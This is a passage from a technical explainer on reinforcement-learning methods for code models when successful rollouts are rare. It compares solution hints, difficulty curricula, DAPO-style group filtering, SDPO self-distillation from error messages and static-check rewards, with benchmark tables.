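| Syntax tree | 25% | 65.9 | 14.9 | 68.9 | 15.9 |
| Syntax tree | 50% | 67.5 | 16.2 | 68.7 | 16.5 |
| Syntax tree | 75% | 64.2 | 15.9 | 64.8 | 16.3 |

With the test reward, seven of the nine hint settings raised the HumanEval score by 10 to 15 points. Revealing a random quarter of the solution raised that score from 53.9% to 68.1%, and the LiveCodeBench score from 14.9% to 16.3%. The best LiveCodeBench score with Pylint was 0.2 points higher, and that run also used hints. On HumanEval, the best run with tests and the best run with Pylint both scored 68.9%, so Pylint's 13-point lead without hints disappears when hints are allowed with both rewards.

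Each setting had one run and the starting score is unknown, as with the unhinted runs, so the hints may only have prevented damage from training on tests. Ouyang and colleagues also don't report how often the hinted programs passed during training, so we can't confirm that the hints worked by making success more common.

Revealing too much of the solution can hurt performance. With the Pylint reward, revealing a random 75% cut the HumanEval score from 67.1% to 32.1% and the MBPP score from 61.7% to 31.9%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that heavy hints weaken the learning signal because the model no longer has to work out the program's structure. If the model sees all of `S.remove(max(S))` except one S, it can fill the gap from nearby tokens without knowing why the program removes the maximum. During evaluation, it has to plan the whole program itself. Heavy hints can also bring back zero-signal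 groups, because rollouts that share most of their text tend to get the same reward.

A weaker signal doesn't fully explain these results, because it should leave a model close to where it started, not halve its score. The run that fell to 32.1% on HumanEval also reached 16.2% on LiveCodeBench, better than the run without hints.

Newer methods adjust the amount of help to the task. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) changes how much of the beginning of a solution it reveals until the policy succeeds at a chosen rate, and reveals nothing if the policy already reaches that rate unaided. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals the first piece of a solution only after every unaided attempt has failed, and keeps a guided answer only if its reward is higher than that of every unaided one.

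For code, *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) uses hints about the critical steps, such as the right data structure or an edge case, and gradually withdraws them. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised its 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's LiveCodeBench score by 4.9 points and its Codeforces rating by 238. Li and colleagues' runs with the same model reached about 41% on contest problems, so success wasn't rare for it overall. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on revealed solutions can teach a model approaches that don't generalise.

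### Choosing tasks by difficulty

A developer without reference solutions can choose tasks that the policy already solves some of the time. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that under GRPO with a pass/fail reward, the average size of a rollout's advantage is

2√(p(1 − p))

where p is the success rate. This is 1 when the policy solves the task half the time, 0.20 at a success rate of 1%, and 0.06 at 0.1%. A curriculum can therefore start with tasks near 50% and move to harder ones as the policy improves.

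Practice on easier tasks helps only if it carries over to the hard ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* tested this with puzzles in an invented programming language, where each program sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The target puzzles require a program that accepts any tape containing a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each.

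After training on basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised matching colour patterns and then mastered nearly all the target puzzles. Another copy practised reading the colours as binary digits and comparing the result with a threshold, and its success rate on the target puzzles stayed low. The two kinds of practice puzzle were about equally hard, but only the pattern-matching puzzles resembled the target puzzles.

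The software can also reuse solutions once the policy has found a few. In another experiment on the target puzzles, it added as many as three recent successes to each new group for the same problem. The sudden rise in success came earlier than without this replay, but the model then improved more slowly, probably because the replayed solutions came from earlier versions of the policy.

In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) got good results by shifting training towards the hardest tasks instead of those of medium difficulty. They first trained a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 9,000 contest problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They then used LiveCodeBench's 175 newest problems, keeping the hardest 72, then 50, then 25, with 64 to 80 rollouts per problem. The table gives pass@1 on newer contests.

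| Reinforcement learning | Codeforces | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 57.8% |
| All 9,000 problems | 10.2% | 59.2% |
| All 175 LiveCodeBench problems | 10.5% | 29.6% |
| Hardest LiveCodeBench problems only | 14.2% | 55.0% |
| First stage, then the hardest problems | 18.2% | 65.3% |

The Codeforces test has only 33 problems, so the rise from 11.5% to 18.2% equals about two more solved problems. The stage with hard problems also had many more rollouts per problem, so the comparison can't separate the effect of task selection from that of extra sampling.

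A smaller experiment suggests that sampling a few successes isn't always enough. Zhu, Cai and colleagues trained the model on just four problems, with eight rollouts each. Within 60 steps, its success rate on two of them rose from 16% and 22% to about 80%, but on another it stayed at 12.5%. At that rate, about two in three groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success, so a lack of successes can't fully explain why the model didn't improve on that problem.

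### Discarding groups and drawing replacements

*DAPO* (2025) replaces zero-signal groups with new ones, which requires neither solutions nor graded tasks. In experiments on mathematics, adding this filter to the method's other improvements raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42% to 50%. The filter was mainly meant to address the growing number of problems that the model always solved. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used similar filtering when training a code model, with 16 and later 32 rollouts per problem.

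The cost rises steeply when success is rare. A group of G rollouts is mixed with probability

u = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

so the software must generate G/u rollouts, on average, for each group it keeps. *DAPO* used batches of 512 groups with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 in total. The table shows how many rollouts it would take to fill such a batch if every task had the same success rate.

| Success rate | Groups sampled for each one kept | Rollouts needed to fill the batch |
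|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 8,192 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 10,100 |
| 1% | 6.7 | 55,100 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 516,000 |
| 0.01% | 625 | 5.1 million |

When the success rate p is low, each usable group takes about 1/p rollouts, whatever the group size. If p falls tenfold, filling the batch takes about ten times as many rollouts, and if p is 0, the batch never fills.

When tasks vary in difficulty, the batch fills, but mostly with easier tasks. If half the tasks have a 50% success rate and half have 0.1%, only about 8 of the 512 groups will come from the hard half. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for this and instead gives harder tasks more rollouts. The extra rollouts keep those tasks in the training data, but a task with success rate p still takes about 1/p attempts per success.

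### Learning from error messages

Failed programs often produce an error message, which a pass/fail reward throws away. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use it in a method called SDPO. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's predictions. In SDPO, both are versions of the same model, but the teacher also sees the feedback on the student's attempt. The method works as follows:

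1. The policy writes a program, and the software runs it against the tests.
2. The software adds the feedback to the prompt. This might be a division-by-zero error, with its line number and the input that caused it. If another rollout in the group passed, the prompt includes that program too.
3. With this longer prompt, the model recalculates the probability of each token in the original program. It doesn't write a new one.
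4. Training moves the policy's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with it.

The advantage of a token is

A = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the token's advantage is log(1/6), or about −1.8. Tokens that the feedback makes more likely get positive advantages. In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n and received feedback to exclude n. The recalculated probabilities showed that the end of the range needed to change. SDPO can therefore learn from a group in which every program fails and penalize particular tokens.

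Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems. Its score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. Much of SDPO's gain depended on some rollouts succeeding. In shorter runs, it reached 48.3% with error messages and successful programs from the same group, but 39.9% with error messages alone, which are the only feedback available when every rollout fails.

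They also tested SDPO on nine problems that the original model solved less than about once in 2,000 attempts. This time, they trained on one problem at a time until the model found a solution. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO succeeded in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model. They excluded problems that none of the compared methods had solved.

However, the main experiment used the same problems for training and testing SDPO, with half of each problem's tests hidden during training. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with separate training and test problems. The table gives the percentage-point change in score on the unseen problems after 200 steps.

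| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO improved on the training problems, including their hidden tests, so it wasn't just fitting the visible tests. But the improvement didn't transfer to new problems. Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps with both Qwen models, whereas the original comparison had stopped at about 80. Poor transfer matters less in the one-problem experiment, where the aim is only to solve that problem.

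SDPO also needs a model that can interpret the feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. But a large model doesn't guarantee that feedback will help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model writing code for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% without it. Scores varied a lot between the three random seeds, but feedback didn't improve the score with any of them.

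### What each method needs

| Method | Requirement | Main weakness when success is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | A correct solution to each hard task | Too much help can weaken learning |
| Easier tasks first | Tasks of graded difficulty, related to the hard ones | The skills may not transfer |
| Filtering and extra sampling | More compute | The cost grows as 1/p |
| SDPO | Informative feedback and a capable model | The gains may not transfer to new tasks |
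| Static check | A parser, compiler or linter | A higher score may not mean more working programs |

A static check is the easiest of these to add, since it needs no solutions, related tasks or successful rollouts. Hints are a better first choice for a developer who already has reference solutions, because the reward still depends on whether the program works. Running the tests on each reference solution beforehand also exposes some faulty tasks whose tests no correct program could pass.

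SDPO could also use static checks, because the feedback it takes can be any text, including compiler or linter messages. The choice of messages would matter, since feedback about a missing docstring would teach the policy to write docstrings, just as a Pylint reward does.
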